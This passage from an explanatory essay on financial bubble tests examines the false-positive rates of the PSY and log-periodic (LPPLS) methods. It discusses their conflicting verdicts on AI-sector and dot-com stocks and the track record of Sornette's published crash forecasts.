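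The tests also disagree about when the Nasdaq bubble began. Sarkar and Wells date the start to April 1995, while the PWY test dates it to June 1995. The earliest Nasdaq alarm from Astill and colleagues came in January 1996. The PSY test puts the start of the main episode in November 1999, four months before the peak. The data differ somewhat, but a range of more than four years makes it hard to say how late any test was.

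### When the technology is real

A bubble test can also go wrong because the economy itself is changing. Chen and colleagues modelled a new technology that raises dividend growth slowly at first, then strongly, and then less and less until companies have fully adopted it. Plotted over time, the extra growth forms a hump. Investors foresee this growth and pay for it in advance. In the model, the logarithm of the price–dividend ratio is a constant plus

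$$\mathcal{T}_t=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\rho^{\,j}\,\delta_{t+1+j}$$

where $\delta$ is the extra growth in each future period and $\rho$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. As the best years come closer, this sum grows, and for many shapes of hump it grows faster and faster at first. Once the best years have passed, it shrinks. The price–dividend ratio therefore soars and falls back like a bubble, although every price is a correct valuation. Subtracting a straight trend line doesn't solve the problem, because the test responds to the curve that remains.

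Chen and colleagues then simulated economies with such a technology and no bubble. They ran the PSY test on 200 series for each size of hump. Each series had 300 periods, and the hump lasted for 120 of them. The second column of the table shows how much the technology's extra growth multiplies dividends by the end.

| Extra growth per period at the peak | Effect on dividends | False alarms, price | False alarms, price–dividend ratio |
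|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.5% | 2% |
| 0.02 | × 3.3 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.04 | × 11 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.08 | × 120 | 34% | 64% |
| 0.15 | × 8,100 | 93.5% | 100% |

The paper's headline figures, 93% and 100%, come from the last row, which assumes a technology that multiplies dividends by 8,100 on top of normal growth. No technology has ever done this. Chen and colleagues defend the peak of 0.15 by noting that leading AI companies' earnings grew 30 to 50% a year in 2023 and 2024. But that comparison treats each period as a year, so the hump of 120 periods would last 120 years. If the periods are months, the hump lasts a more realistic ten years, but extra growth of 0.15 means about 15% a month.

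We can roughly correct for this by converting the figures to monthly ones. Extra growth of 15% a year is 1.25% a month, and the random variation in dividends is about 3.5 times smaller over a month than over a year. Relative to that variation, the hump is then about as large as the one in the 0.04 row, where the false positive rate is around 9%. This is only an estimate, because the discount factor would change as well. But it suggests that a realistic technology boom might double the false positive rate rather than raise it to nearly 100%.

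Uncertainty can raise the false alarm rate. In another set of simulations, investors had to learn over time how much the technology would matter. With a peak of 0.04, false alarms for the price–dividend ratio rose from 10% when investors already knew this to 29% when they were very unsure. The basic argument is sound, but the 93% figure is a poor guide to how often the mistake happens.

### Removing the technology

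Chen and colleagues propose subtracting the effect of technology from the price and testing what is left. In the simulations this brought the false positive rate back to 4.5% for prices, but the researchers knew the exact effect because they had built it into the simulated data. In one illustrative run with both a technology boom and a bubble, the ordinary test raised an alarm 41 periods before the bubble began. The adjusted test raised no alarm before the bubble, but it took 84 of the bubble's 100 periods to detect it.

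For real markets, they have to estimate the effect of technology on prices. They take a period they believe had no bubbles and relate the Nasdaq index to three measures of technology: investment in information technology, productivity, and patents granted. They then use this relationship to calculate what the index should have been in later years, and run the PSY test on the gap between the actual and calculated index.

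For the dot-com years, the adjusted test statistic was 1.952, barely above the 10% critical value of 1.918 and below the 5% one. The test found explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000. That finding disappears if the training period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, or if the technology measures are lagged by three or six months.

For 2020 to 2025, the adjusted test statistic was −0.275, far from the critical value. It stayed insignificant in every variation except one with nine economic and technological measures, which was significant at the 10% level. On average, the Nasdaq was about 17% below the level the technology measures implied.

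This non-rejection is weak evidence against a bubble, because a bubble can raise the technology measures too. When share prices soar, companies find it easier to raise money for data centres, and the adjustment then treats the extra spending as a reason for higher share prices. Chen and colleagues write the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{noise} + (1-\theta)\times\text{bubble}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of the bubble that the technology measures absorb. If $\theta$ is 0.8, only a fifth of the bubble is left to detect. In their estimates for 2006 to 2019, 1% more investment in information technology goes with a share index about 2.1% higher. At that rate, a bubble that raised prices by 30% would vanish completely if it also raised such investment by 13%.

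They acknowledge this problem and interpret the two possible results differently. If the adjusted test still finds explosive growth, this feedback can only have made that growth harder to detect. If it finds none, the technology measures may have absorbed the bubble. They checked whether share returns predicted the technology measures during the AI boom and found no sign of it, but a check on only about three years of monthly data could easily miss a slow effect. Another check showed that the relationship between technology and prices was not stable over time. The test also only just detects the dot-com bubble, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

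### Two verdicts on AI shares

Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI rally shows no explosive growth beyond what technology explains, whereas Sarkar and Wells report "pervasive exuberance" in AI shares. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because neither finds explosive growth in the Nasdaq index during the AI boom, even without adjusting for technology. The ordinary test's detection of explosive growth in the index comes entirely from 1999 and 2000, although Chen and colleagues describe the AI rally as a case in which the ordinary test detects explosive growth and the adjusted test does not. The adjustment therefore did not remove a false alarm about the AI boom.

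The ordinary test may also have been too insensitive to raise an alarm. Because its windows in the 1975 to 2025 series were at least 50 months long, every window that ended during the rally also included the slump that ended in October 2022. Including the slump makes steady acceleration harder to detect.

The substantial differences are in the results for individual companies. Chen and colleagues also tested the share prices of seven large technology companies, adjusting each price for that company's own revenue and research spending. The table shows where each test found explosive growth.

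| Company | PSY test, unadjusted | PSY test, adjusted | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | yes | no | yes |
| Nvidia | yes | no | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | no | no |
| Tesla | yes | yes | no |
| Apple | no | yes | no |
| Amazon | no | no | no |
| Meta | no | no | no |

For Alphabet and Nvidia, the unadjusted PSY test gives the same result as Sarkar and Wells, and the results differ only after the adjustment. Sarkar and Wells test prices alone. If Nvidia's revenue grew explosively along with its share price, the price could have been explosive, as Sarkar and Wells conclude, and still be explained by revenue and research, as Chen and colleagues conclude. Whether that amounts to a bubble depends on whether the revenue growth was sustainable, which neither test measures.

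The Tesla results conflict mainly because they cover different years. Both studies find an explosive episode in 2020 and 2021, before the period in the last column begins. The Apple result is harder to explain because the adjustment created a signal that was not there before. Revenue and research spending explained only 41% of the variation in Apple's share price during the training period, so the new signal may be due more to this poor fit than to Apple itself.

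The two studies also differ in the dates and companies they cover. Sarkar and Wells use daily prices up to early 2026 and date the start of Alphabet's bubble to October 2025. The monthly data of Chen and colleagues end in December 2025, so they include at most three months of that bubble. Sarkar and Wells also find explosive growth in four other companies (TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir), none of which Chen and colleagues tested.

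"Pervasive" is a strong word for 6 out of 12 companies when the 12 were chosen because they were the largest in the AI boom. Sarkar and Wells also calculated 95% confidence intervals for the growth coefficient of each share. Only the interval for Micron, a memory chip maker, lay entirely in the explosive range.

### Can later prices settle it?

Krugman described a sharp fall in AI shares at one point in 2026, but a fall does not show which study is right. Sarkar and Wells would expect a fall if a bubble burst, but in Chen and colleagues' model, prices also fall relative to dividends once the technology matures, even without a bubble.

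A continued rise in price would not settle whether an alarm was false, either. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to August 2024 in one part of their paper and to September in another. But the share price reached $147 that November, up from $18 in January 2023, and in March 2026 Nvidia was worth more than any other company they studied. The bubble "collapsed" only in the sense that the test statistic fell below the threshold that marks a bubble's end. If a bubble can end this way, almost any later price is consistent with the alarm.

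Later revenues would be more informative than later prices, because Chen and colleagues cite technology to justify the rally. If AI companies' revenues fell far short of what their 2025 share prices implied, that explanation would look weaker, although investors might still have made a reasonable mistake.

Prices could show whether a narrower claim was true, such as that a 40% fall would follow within two years of an alarm, but Sarkar and Wells did not make that claim. If they had, the falls would have to come by autumn 2027, because their alarms for TSMC, Alphabet and Micron date from September and October 2025. The three alarms together would count as little more than one case.

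## How often do log-periodic models see a bubble that is not there?

Log-periodic models are based on a more specific pattern than the PSY test. The price has to accelerate towards a particular date, with oscillations that get shorter as the date approaches. Estimates of how often researchers find this pattern in prices without a bubble range from 0.2% to about 85%, mainly because researchers count different things as a detection.

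### The curve and the herding story

The LPPLS model describes the logarithm of a price with a curve that has seven parameters:

$$\ln p(t) = A + \tau^m\,\big[B + C\cos(\omega\ln\tau-\phi)\big], \qquad \tau = t_c-t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the price on date $t$, and $\tau$ is the time left until the curve ends. The table lists the seven parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $t_c$ | The critical time, when the curve ends |
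| $A$ | The logarithm of the price at the critical time |
| $B$ | The size of the acceleration, negative in a bubble |
| $m$ | How sharply the price accelerates, between 0 and 1 |
| $C$ | The size of the oscillations |
| $\omega$ | How quickly the oscillations shorten |
| $\phi$ | A shift of the oscillations in time |

The equation is still in use. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which evaluates whether AI is in a financial bubble, includes it and warns that fitting it has always been difficult.

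The growth rate rises without limit near the critical time, but the price stays finite. Each oscillation is shorter than the one before by a factor of $e^{2\pi/\omega}$, which is about 2.7 when $\omega$ is 6.36, a typical value for past crashes. If one oscillation peaks 730 days before the critical time, the next three peak about 272, 101 and 38 days before it.

*Crashes as Critical Points*, by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, offers an explanation for the curve. In its model, some traders copy their neighbours, and the copying gets stronger as the bubble grows. Near a critical point, they may all sell at once. Other traders know about the danger and stay in the market only if prices rise fast enough to compensate them for the risk. If a crash would take 30% off the price, a 2% chance of a crash next month means the price has to rise by an extra 0.6% that month, and a 10% chance means it has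 to rise by an extra 3%. The price therefore accelerates as a crash becomes more likely. The oscillations come from a further assumption, that traders form a hierarchy of small groups within larger ones.

In this theory, a crash is most likely at the critical time but never certain. Yan and colleagues cite preliminary work in which about a third of bubbles ended smoothly.

The theory used to justify the curve implies that it should never fall during a bubble, because the chance of a crash cannot be negative. This is easy to check, but Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, point out that some early fits broke this rule because researchers had not required the curve to obey it.

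### From many fits to one indicator

A computer fits the curve by choosing the parameters that bring it closest to the observed prices. It always returns values for the seven parameters, whether or not the pattern exists (Liberatore, 2018, *Financial LPPL Bubbles with Mean-Reverting Noise in the Frequency Domain*). These values also depend on which stretch of prices the researcher chooses, so users of the model fit it to many stretches and check how far the results agree.

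After the oil price peaked in 2008, Yan and colleagues fitted a log-periodic model to the bubble using about 20 windows, which started between April 2003 and January 2008 and all ended on 23 May 2008. They dropped any fit that put the critical time more than six months after that date. The middle 80% of the remaining critical times ran from 17 May to 14 July, and the oil price peaked on 3 July.

They call this range an 80% confidence interval, but it measures only how much the estimated end date changes when the window starts on a different date. All the windows share the same final months, so their estimates can be close to each other and all be wrong. Testing whether such ranges contain the end of a bubble 80% of the time requires collecting many of them and counting how many do.

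The confidence indicator that Shu and Zhu used for Chinese stocks is the fraction of windows whose fits pass the filters. Since every window produces a fit, the indicator relies entirely on the filters to distinguish bubbles from ordinary prices.

### Good fits to the wrong curves

A close fit does not show that a log-periodic pattern is present. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) tested the model on simulated measurements from communication networks, but their controls are just as useful for finance. They fitted the curve to series with no oscillations and recorded R-squared, the share of the variation that the curve explains. It was 1.000 for a smooth power law and 0.996 for an S-shaped curve, compared with 0.999 for series that did contain the pattern.

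The power-law result was inevitable, because the LPPLS curve becomes a power law when $C$ is zero. The S-curve result is more worrying, because an S-curve levels off instead of accelerating towards a critical time, yet the LPPLS curve still fit it with one broad oscillation. The LPPLS curve can fit a random walk in a similar way. Each day's price starts from the previous day's, so prices drift in long, slow swings that a bending, oscillating curve can follow.

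Jeevanige and colleagues then counted how many full oscillations each fitted curve contained:

$$N = \frac{\omega}{2\pi}\,\ln\frac{t_c-t_1}{t_c-t_2}$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of the window. Real log-periodic series had about four. But a rule that accepted any series with at least three oscillations also accepted many that had none, as the table shows for 40 simulated series of each kind.

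| Series without oscillations | Accepted by the count alone | Accepted by all four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 85% | 0% |
| Pure noise | 60% | 0% |
| Straight line | 3% | 0% |
| S-curve | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential growth | 0% | 0% |

Adding three checks eliminated the errors. The oscillations had to show up in a separate test for periodic patterns, explain at least 10% of what a plain power law left unexplained, and improve the fit by more than their extra parameters would be expected to. Every series with real oscillations of normal size still passed all four checks. The checks missed 15% of series when the oscillations were only 2% as large as the power-law term, and none at 5%.

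Yan and colleagues define a bubble as faster-than-exponential growth, and a power law of this kind meets that definition. The rule found oscillations that were not there, but a user of the LPPLS model would still want an alarm, so the 85% is not a false positive rate for bubbles. The 60% for pure noise is harder to justify on these grounds.

The 0% rate can't be applied to share prices either, because the controls did not include a random walk, the usual model of a price without a bubble. With 40 series of each kind, a count of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

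### Limits learned from past crashes

In finance, the usual filters limit the parameters to ranges that researchers took from fits to earlier crashes. Brée and Joseph quote ranges of 0.15 to 0.51 for $m$ and 4.8 to 7.9 for $\omega$. They say users tend to rely on these limits instead of testing how well the curve fits.

Brée and Joseph fitted the log-periodic model to the rises before 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had parameters within the published limits. With 11 cases, the true share of fits within those limits could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. Brée and Joseph concluded that the herding mechanism does not explain the fits, but found that the model could have predicted the index's large fall in the global financial crisis.

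Brée and Joseph started from crashes, so their count shows how often the model misses a crash. It can't show how often the model gives a false alarm, where prices meet the limits but no crash follows.

Researchers can also catch more crashes by widening the limits. In *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*, Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009) allowed $m$ to range from 0.1 to 0.9 and $\omega$ from 6 to 13. They listed fits for seven famous episodes, including the Nasdaq in 2000 and Shanghai in 2007, as evidence that the pattern is universal. Only two of the seven would pass under the narrower ranges that Brée and Joseph quote. Shanghai fell slightly outside even the wider limits, with an $m$ of 0.905. Lin and colleagues note that moving the window by a few days brings $m$ back inside the limits. That is true, but they could not have chosen to move it without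 knowing what result they wanted.

### Eighty-eight years of the Dow

A fairer test applies the filters to a long price history, including the years without a crash. In *Predicting critical crashes?*, first published in 2003, v. Bothmer and Meister (2018) did this for the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. They fitted the curve to a 750-day window every five trading days, which gave 4,761 fits. They defined a crash as an unbroken run of falling days that took more than 15% off the index, and found four, in 1929, 1932, 1933 and 1987. They counted an alarm as correct if a crash followed within a year.

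| Condition for an alarm | Alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The curve fits closely | 1,804 | 4% |
| The critical time is less than a year away | 2,015 | 7% |
| $\omega$ is between 7 and 13 | 882 | 9% |
| The implied chance of a crash is never negative | 372 | 26% |
| $\omega$ is between 7 and 13 and the chance is never negative | 120 | 54% |
| Base rate | | 5% |

Choosing dates by how closely the model fit was no better than choosing them at random. The most useful single filter follows from the theory, which is a point in the theory's favour. It requires that the chance of a crash not be negative, and it raised precision to about five times the base rate without any tuning.

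The 54% is less reliable, partly because v. Bothmer and Meister chose the range for $\omega$ after noticing that the values before crashes in the same data clustered around 9. That part of the result is therefore an in-sample fit. The 120 alarms are also far from independent, since neighbouring windows share almost all their prices. The main clusters of alarms came before the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and in 1997, when no fall reached 15%. If each cluster counts as one warning, the filters gave two correct warnings and one false one, which is much less impressive than 65 correct alarms out of 120. They gave no direct warning of the crashes of 1932 and 1933, which v. Bothmer and Meister regard as the aftermath of 1929.

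Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2008 and reported a much better result. They found that 14 of 563 windows, or 2.5%, fell within their limits, the same share as under the strictest rule for the Dow. They write that all 14 came before well-known crashes and conclude that false positives are very rare.

Lin and colleagues' list of windows does not support this. One window ended in February 1994, which matches none of the four bubbles they say the model identified. Nine others ended in 1997 or 1998, before falls that v. Bothmer and Meister considered too small to count as crashes in the Dow. That leaves three windows before the crash of 1987 and one from September 1999. Lin and colleagues had not set how large a crash had to be or how soon after a window it had to happen, so almost any fall that people remembered could count.

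### Why one study finds 0.2% and another 85%

Lin and colleagues also measured false positives on simulated prices that contained no bubbles. They generated the prices with a GARCH model set to resemble the S&P 500. GARCH is a standard model of returns in which turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Only 0.2% of 1,000 series of varying length met the parameter limits, as did 0.1% of 1,000 longer ones.

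Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, got a very different result with another kind of bubble-free price. He drew at random from the real monthly returns of the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2022 and compounded the draws into 1,000 artificial price histories. He did the same with daily returns from 1980 to 1986. Random drawing keeps the typical size of gains and losses but destroys any pattern in their order. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 1% found a log-periodic signal in 84.8% of the monthly series and 82.8% of the daily ones. For gold futures, the figure was 81%.

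Grobys tested the residuals, the gaps between the price and the fitted curve. These gaps should keep returning to zero if the price follows the curve, but one might expect them to drift away from zero if the price is a random walk unrelated to it. Researchers check this with the standard augmented Dickey–Fuller test and compare the result with a published table of critical values.

The table is for raw data, but these gaps come from a curve already fitted to stay as close to the price as possible. They therefore stay small and return to zero even if the price is a random walk, so the model can pass the test because of the fitting alone.

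| | Lin and colleagues | Grobys |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble-free prices | Simulated with a GARCH model | Real returns, redrawn at random |
| Parameter limits | Checked after a fit | Imposed during the fit |
| Latest critical time allowed | One year after the data end | As far ahead as the data go back |
| What counts as a false positive | Parameters within the limits | Residuals that pass the test |
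| False positive rate | 0.1% to 0.2% | 82.8% to 84.8% for the S&P 500 |

GARCH prices may be too tame and make the model look better than it is, as Grobys suspects, but this probably explains little of the gap. When he redrew the monthly returns in blocks, which preserves some of the clustering of turbulent months, the test results hardly changed.

How the studies treat the limits matters much more. Lin and colleagues searched more widely and then rejected almost every fit. Grobys searched only within the permitted ranges, so every series met his limits automatically and only the residual test could reject it. Many of his fits would have failed the other study's limits. In at least half of the monthly series, $\omega$ was below 6 and the critical time was 19 years or more away.

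The two studies may agree about the residual test. Lin and colleagues also ran it on their simulated series, and their table lists 94.1% of the varying-length series as failing at the 1% level and 72.8% at the 0.1% level. These can't be failure rates, because more series must fail at a stricter level. They are most likely the shares that passed. If so, 94% of these bubble-free series passed at the 1% level, a higher share than any Grobys found.

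If this reading of Lin and colleagues' tables is right, the residual test contributes almost nothing, and the 0.2% depends entirely on the parameter limits. On the same reading, 69% of all windows passed the residual test at the 0.1% level. Lin and colleagues emphasize that all 14 accepted windows of the S&P 500 also passed, but those windows come from about five separate episodes, and five random windows would all pass about 16% of the time.

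The 0.2% is therefore a fair estimate for someone who fits freely, applies strict limits afterwards and believes GARCH describes ordinary prices well. The 85% is fair for someone who builds the limits into the fit and then relies on the residual test with the usual table, which Grobys describes as common practice.

### The signal before October 1987

Grobys replaces the published critical values with ones he gets by running the whole procedure, including the fit, on each of the 1,000 artificial series, which contain no bubble. A more negative test statistic is stronger evidence for the model. For the daily series, the 1% critical value falls from −2.57 to −5.19.

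The test gives −2.62 for the S&P 500 from January 1980 to December 1986, a period that ends 202 trading days before the crash of 19 October 1987. Of the artificial series, 81% gave a result at least as strong, so the real prices followed the curve less convincingly than a typical random series did. The usual table would make the same result significant at the 1% level, and it would look like an early warning. Against the artificial series, the signal in the monthly data also disappears, and the one in gold is significant only at the 10% level.

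Grobys also ran a simple test for explosive prices on the same artificial series. At the nominal 1% level, it raised false alarms in 13% of the monthly series and 8.7% of the daily ones, which is too many but far fewer than the residual test raised. It found nothing unusual in the real prices of 1980 to 1986 either.

This doesn't prove that there was no bubble in 1986. Grobys acknowledges that a single test on seven years of prices could easily miss a short burst of acceleration at the end. *Critical Crashes*, an early paper by the model's supporters, had also reported that prices ending a year or more before the 1987 crash were not enough for a conclusion. In Lin and colleagues' test on the S&P 500, the earliest accepted window before the crash ended on 24 April 1987, nearly four months after Grobys's data stop. His correction removes the evidence for a warning in 1986, but it doesn't remove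 the evidence for one in the summer of 1987.

The later evidence is stronger, but it comes from windows whose end date was chosen with knowledge of the crash. Lin and colleagues fitted the curve to windows ending on 30 September 1987, less than three weeks before the crash, and all 32 windows that began in March 1984 or later met their limits.

They also compared three models of the months before the crash. The LPPLS curve explained the data about 150 times better than a random walk with steady growth, but an accelerating curve without oscillations did at least as well. They attribute this to the extra assumptions that the oscillations require. Their best example therefore supports acceleration but not the log-periodic part of the model.

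Even when the curve fits, the critical time can be very uncertain. Grobys and two earlier studies used the same daily prices up to the end of 1986 and estimated that the critical time was 109, 158 and 294 trading days away. The crash came after 202 trading days.

The problem is clearer in the long monthly series. Grobys restarted the fit from 500 random points, and 263 attempts reached a solution. Their critical times ranged from spring 2025 to autumn 2174, the latest date he allowed. At least half of these solutions had an error within about 0.1% of the best one, so critical times decades apart fit the prices almost equally well.

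### What the replies establish

Supporters of the model can fairly object that Grobys's 85% is not the confidence indicator's false positive rate, because he tests one check on one window, whereas the indicator combines many windows and several filters. But neither Grobys nor Lin and colleagues ran the full indicator on prices without bubbles, so their studies don't give its false positive rate either.

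We can put a rough upper limit on how often the indicator gives a false signal. Suppose 0.2% of fits to bubble-free prices pass the filters, as in the GARCH simulations. The indicator's average value is then 0.002. Before two of the three Chinese crashes that Shu and Zhu studied, the indicator peaked at roughly 0.10. It can't reach that level on more than 2% of bubble-free dates, because those dates alone would push the average above 0.002. Over Shu and Zhu's 638 readings, that allows up to about 13 false signals. If the pass rate is instead 1.2%, as it was under v. Bothmer and Meister's strictest rule when no crash followed, the limit rises to 12% of dates. The true rates could be much lower, and Shu and Zhu's windows and filters are different, so a proper simulation is still needed.

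Sornette and Zhao (2021) use real prices to defend the indicator in *Bubbles for Fama from Sornette*, whose title is a reply to the study by Greenwood and colleagues. They say they have significant evidence against Fama's view that nobody has found a way to identify bubbles. Their method, superposed epoch analysis, lines up many events on a common day zero and averages what happened around it. They report that the indicator is very good at timing changes in price behaviour, and that the timing is better when the indicator is higher.

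This is evidence that the indicator responds to something real, because a method that only picked up noise should not predict the timing of anything. But Sornette and Zhao count a change whether an accelerating rise ends in a crash or large fall or levels off at a price that then holds. They interpret the second outcome as investors slowly catching up with good news, which is not a bubble in the sense of a price far above value. No price can accelerate forever, so a forecast that it will either crash or level off can hardly be wrong except about timing. An investor would need to know in advance which of the two was coming.

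The error diagrams in which Yan and colleagues' method clearly beat random alarms are the best evidence that log-periodic fits can help with data not used to choose the rules. However, Yan and colleagues were forecasting rebounds, not crashes, and they defined a rebound as a day with the lowest price within 200 days on either side. Such a day nearly always follows a fall, so a simple rule that raised an alarm after every steep fall would also beat random alarms. They did not compare their method with such a rule, so the diagrams can't show how much of the success came from the log-periodic curve.

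## What happened when forecasts were fixed in advance?

A forecaster who publishes before the outcome is known cannot tune the filters to a known crash or stop the data just before a known peak. Didier Sornette, the physicist most closely associated with the LPPLS model, has published such forecasts repeatedly, so his group has one of the longest public records of any bubble forecaster. For most of these forecasts, though, nobody had decided in advance what would count as a failure, so they were not fair tests even though they were published early.

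### The 2002 forecast for American shares

By August 2002, American shares had been falling for two years. Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou thought the decline was following an "antibubble", a mirror image of the LPPLS curve in which the critical time lies in the past and the oscillations around the falling price get longer instead of shorter. Sornette had some reason to trust the idea. He and Anders Johansen had fitted such a curve to Japan's Nikkei index in January 1999, and according to Zhou and Sornette in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"*, the index then followed that forecast for more than two years.

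The first forecast for the S&P 500 is dated 24 August 2002, when the index stood at about 940. The forecast curve rose to about 1,000 in the first half of 2003, fell below 700 by mid-2004 and recovered to about 800 by mid-2005. LeCompte, in *When Stock Market Models Crash*, compared this forecast and its many revisions with what the index did. The index reached about 1,000 in June 2003, as forecast, but then kept rising.

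| Forecast made | Low in 2004 | Mid-2005 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | below 700 | about 800 |
| October–December 2002 | well below 700 | below 800 |
| January 2003 | below 700 | below 800 |
| February–May 2003 | just below 600 | about 620 |
| June–November 2003 | above 600 | about 650 |
| Actual index | over 1,100 in mid-2004 | about 1,200 |

New data made the forecast gloomier for most of the first year, and it was gloomiest in the spring of 2003, just as the market was starting to recover. In an interview for *Bear market to return with a vengeance, says physicist*, Sornette said he expected a fall of around 30% to begin by the end of 2003, with a recovery from early 2005.

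A forecast that the index would stay at 940 would have been about 15% too low in mid-2004, while the August 2002 curve was at least 36% too low. Simple rules like this are hard to beat. The website that carries LeCompte's article has graded 1,206 predictions by 42 market commentators since 2022 and found 41% of them right, whereas always predicting a rise would have been right 62% of the time.

### "We stand by our prediction"

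Sornette and Zhou did say early on how people should judge their forecast. In *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*, a March 2003 reply to criticism from Johansen, they admitted missing a severe drop at the start of that year, which they attributed to the coming war in Iraq. They stood by their prediction that the decline would resume after a modest rise, and asked readers to compare forecast and market over the whole period from August 2002 to summer 2004, a test the forecast failed.

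Sornette had announced the pattern with "high statistical significance", but his group's later work shows that such significance can depend heavily on how it is tested. Zhou and Sornette tested whether prices up to August 2003 required a more flexible version of the curve, which would have predicted a later date for the next fall. In a standard test on daily prices, the probability of so large an improvement arising by chance was 8 in a trillion. With weekly prices it was about 1.3%, and when they reshuffled the curve's errors in one-month blocks, to keep neighbouring days together, it was 11%. The standard test greatly overstates the evidence because daily errors resemble each other so much, and Zhou and Sornette warned that using such tests on prices is "very dangerous".

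Zhou and Sornette also set up a good prospective test of whether the antibubble was over. In 2003 they simulated six more months of prices, with some series continuing along the curve and others following random walks, and recorded how much the fitted parameters moved in each case. Real prices up to February 2004 then moved the parameters as the random walks had, and they concluded that the antibubble had ended in the United States. The test had a rule, a deadline and a result that went against them, and most of the forecasts that followed lacked at least one of these.

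They suspected that the Federal Reserve's low interest rates and the weak dollar had distorted American prices, so they repriced the S&P 500 in five other currencies, gold and silver. The curve fitted much better in pounds and euros, about the same in Canadian dollars, Hong Kong dollars and gold, and worse in yen and silver. They concluded that the antibubble was still under way for European investors. With seven alternatives, it isn't surprising that two fitted well. The repricing doesn't make the original forecast right either. The dollar had lost about a fifth of its value against the euro since August 2002, so the index in euros was roughly level in mid-2004, whereas the original forecast was for a loss of more than a quarter.

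### Sornette's account of the failure

Sornette stopped updating the forecast in December 2004. In *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, Zhou and Sornette write that their projections for the American market "have not been verified", though they maintain that these were good for foreign investors and for other developed markets. They blame the failure on a model in which investors respond only to each other, which left out the state of the economy, the Federal Reserve, foreign investors and the dollar.

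Their next results did not support this diagnosis, though it sounds sensible. They added interest rates, volatility and exchange rates to the model and compared how well each version fitted past prices. The more flexible herding curve, with none of these factors, fitted best, which they called their most surprising result. But the version with the best fit need not give the best forecast. The herding curve put the S&P 500 at about 1,080 at the end of 2005 and 980 at the end of 2006, while the index finished those years at about 1,250 and 1,420.

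These forecasts were about how long a decline would last, so they are weak evidence on whether the LPPLS model can detect a bubble, but better evidence on how a forecast can be maintained after it appears to have failed. The formula for an antibubble doesn't specify how long the pattern will last, as Zhou and Sornette acknowledge, so the predicted fall could always be a few months away. The curves also had no stated probabilities. In an update that Safehaven reposted, Sornette described them as the most probable paths rather than certain ones, but without a figure for how probable they were, they can't be scored as good or bad bets.

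### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich ran a much better test from November 2009 to May 2011. The group examined whether bubbles can be diagnosed before they end, and whether forecasts can predict a range of dates for the end more reliably than chance.

Each week Woodard and colleagues fitted the LPPLS curve to thousands of price series and picked out the assets with the strongest signal. They wrote up each forecast as a document, but posted only its hash on a public server that records the date of every upload. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the string completely. Six months later they released the documents, so anyone could recalculate the hashes to check that the forecasts had not changed.

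They first used a formula called MD5. Four days later they added hashes from two stronger formulas, because MD5 was known to be vulnerable to cheating. A forecaster can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, for example one that predicts a crash and one that predicts a boom, and later reveal whichever turned out right.

Woodard and colleagues kept their forecasts secret at first because public forecasts can move prices and because they worried about legal liability. They promised to publish every forecast and said they had no second experiment from which they could pick the winners. Together with the hashes, these assurances address the problem of altered or discarded forecasts. But the hashes did not define a successful forecast, and the researchers conceded that a precise definition would have been better. They had not yet quantified "better than chance" either.

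### Four assets and four verdicts

The group made three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth in late December. For the end of each bubble, it gave a narrow window with a stated probability of 60% and a wide one with 90%. It published the results on 3 May 2010.

| Asset | 90% window | Largest later fall | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 19 Oct – 17 Dec 2009 | 11% in 30 days | Ended in the window |
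| European corporate bonds | 11 Oct 2009 – 9 Feb 2010 | 0.7% in 13 days | Ended just before the forecast |
| Gold | 13 Oct 2009 – 7 Sep 2010 | 13% in 68 days | Ended in the window |
| Cotton | 5 Dec 2009 – 9 Apr 2010 | 12% in 32 days | Probably still a bubble |

None of these falls comes close to a crash of 40%, but the group was not trying to forecast one. It noted that major crashes happen once or twice a decade, so a reliable result would take too long "in relation to, say, an academic career". At that rate, even the six crashes in the earlier example would take 30 to 60 years. Smaller bubbles are a reasonable substitute only if they behave like large ones, which the experiment could not test.

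The bond index is the oddest case. Woodard and colleagues counted a slowdown in its growth from 20% a year to 9.1% as the end of a bubble, although 9.1% is still a good return for investors. The slowdown also came in August and September, before even the wide window opened. The signal had been weak from the start, since only 11 of the 619 stretches of data they tested produced an acceptable fit, compared with 118 of 417 for gold. They later wrote that a newer version of their indicator would have led them to drop this forecast.

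For Brazil, the 11% fall began about two weeks after the wide window closed. The group still counted the forecast as a success because two other measures changed inside the window. The growth rate dropped to nearly zero, and the share of rising days over the previous 90 days peaked at 65% and then went back to about 50%.

That second measure would probably have moved the same way without a bubble. If each day were a coin toss, about two to four series in every thousand would show 65% rising days over 90 days by luck. A search through thousands of series for unusually strong climbs will tend to find such cases, and their share of rising days will then drift back towards 50%. The growth rate has the same problem, because a market picked for its exceptional growth will usually grow more slowly afterwards.

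On 3 May 2010 the group reported that the gold bubble had ended, but its next set of forecasts, with an analysis dated 12 May, listed gold priced in Swiss francs as a bubble. A new bubble may have formed, or the choice of currency may explain the difference. Still, if a bubble can end and reappear this easily, a report that it has ended is not a very useful warning.

### How far do prices fall by chance?

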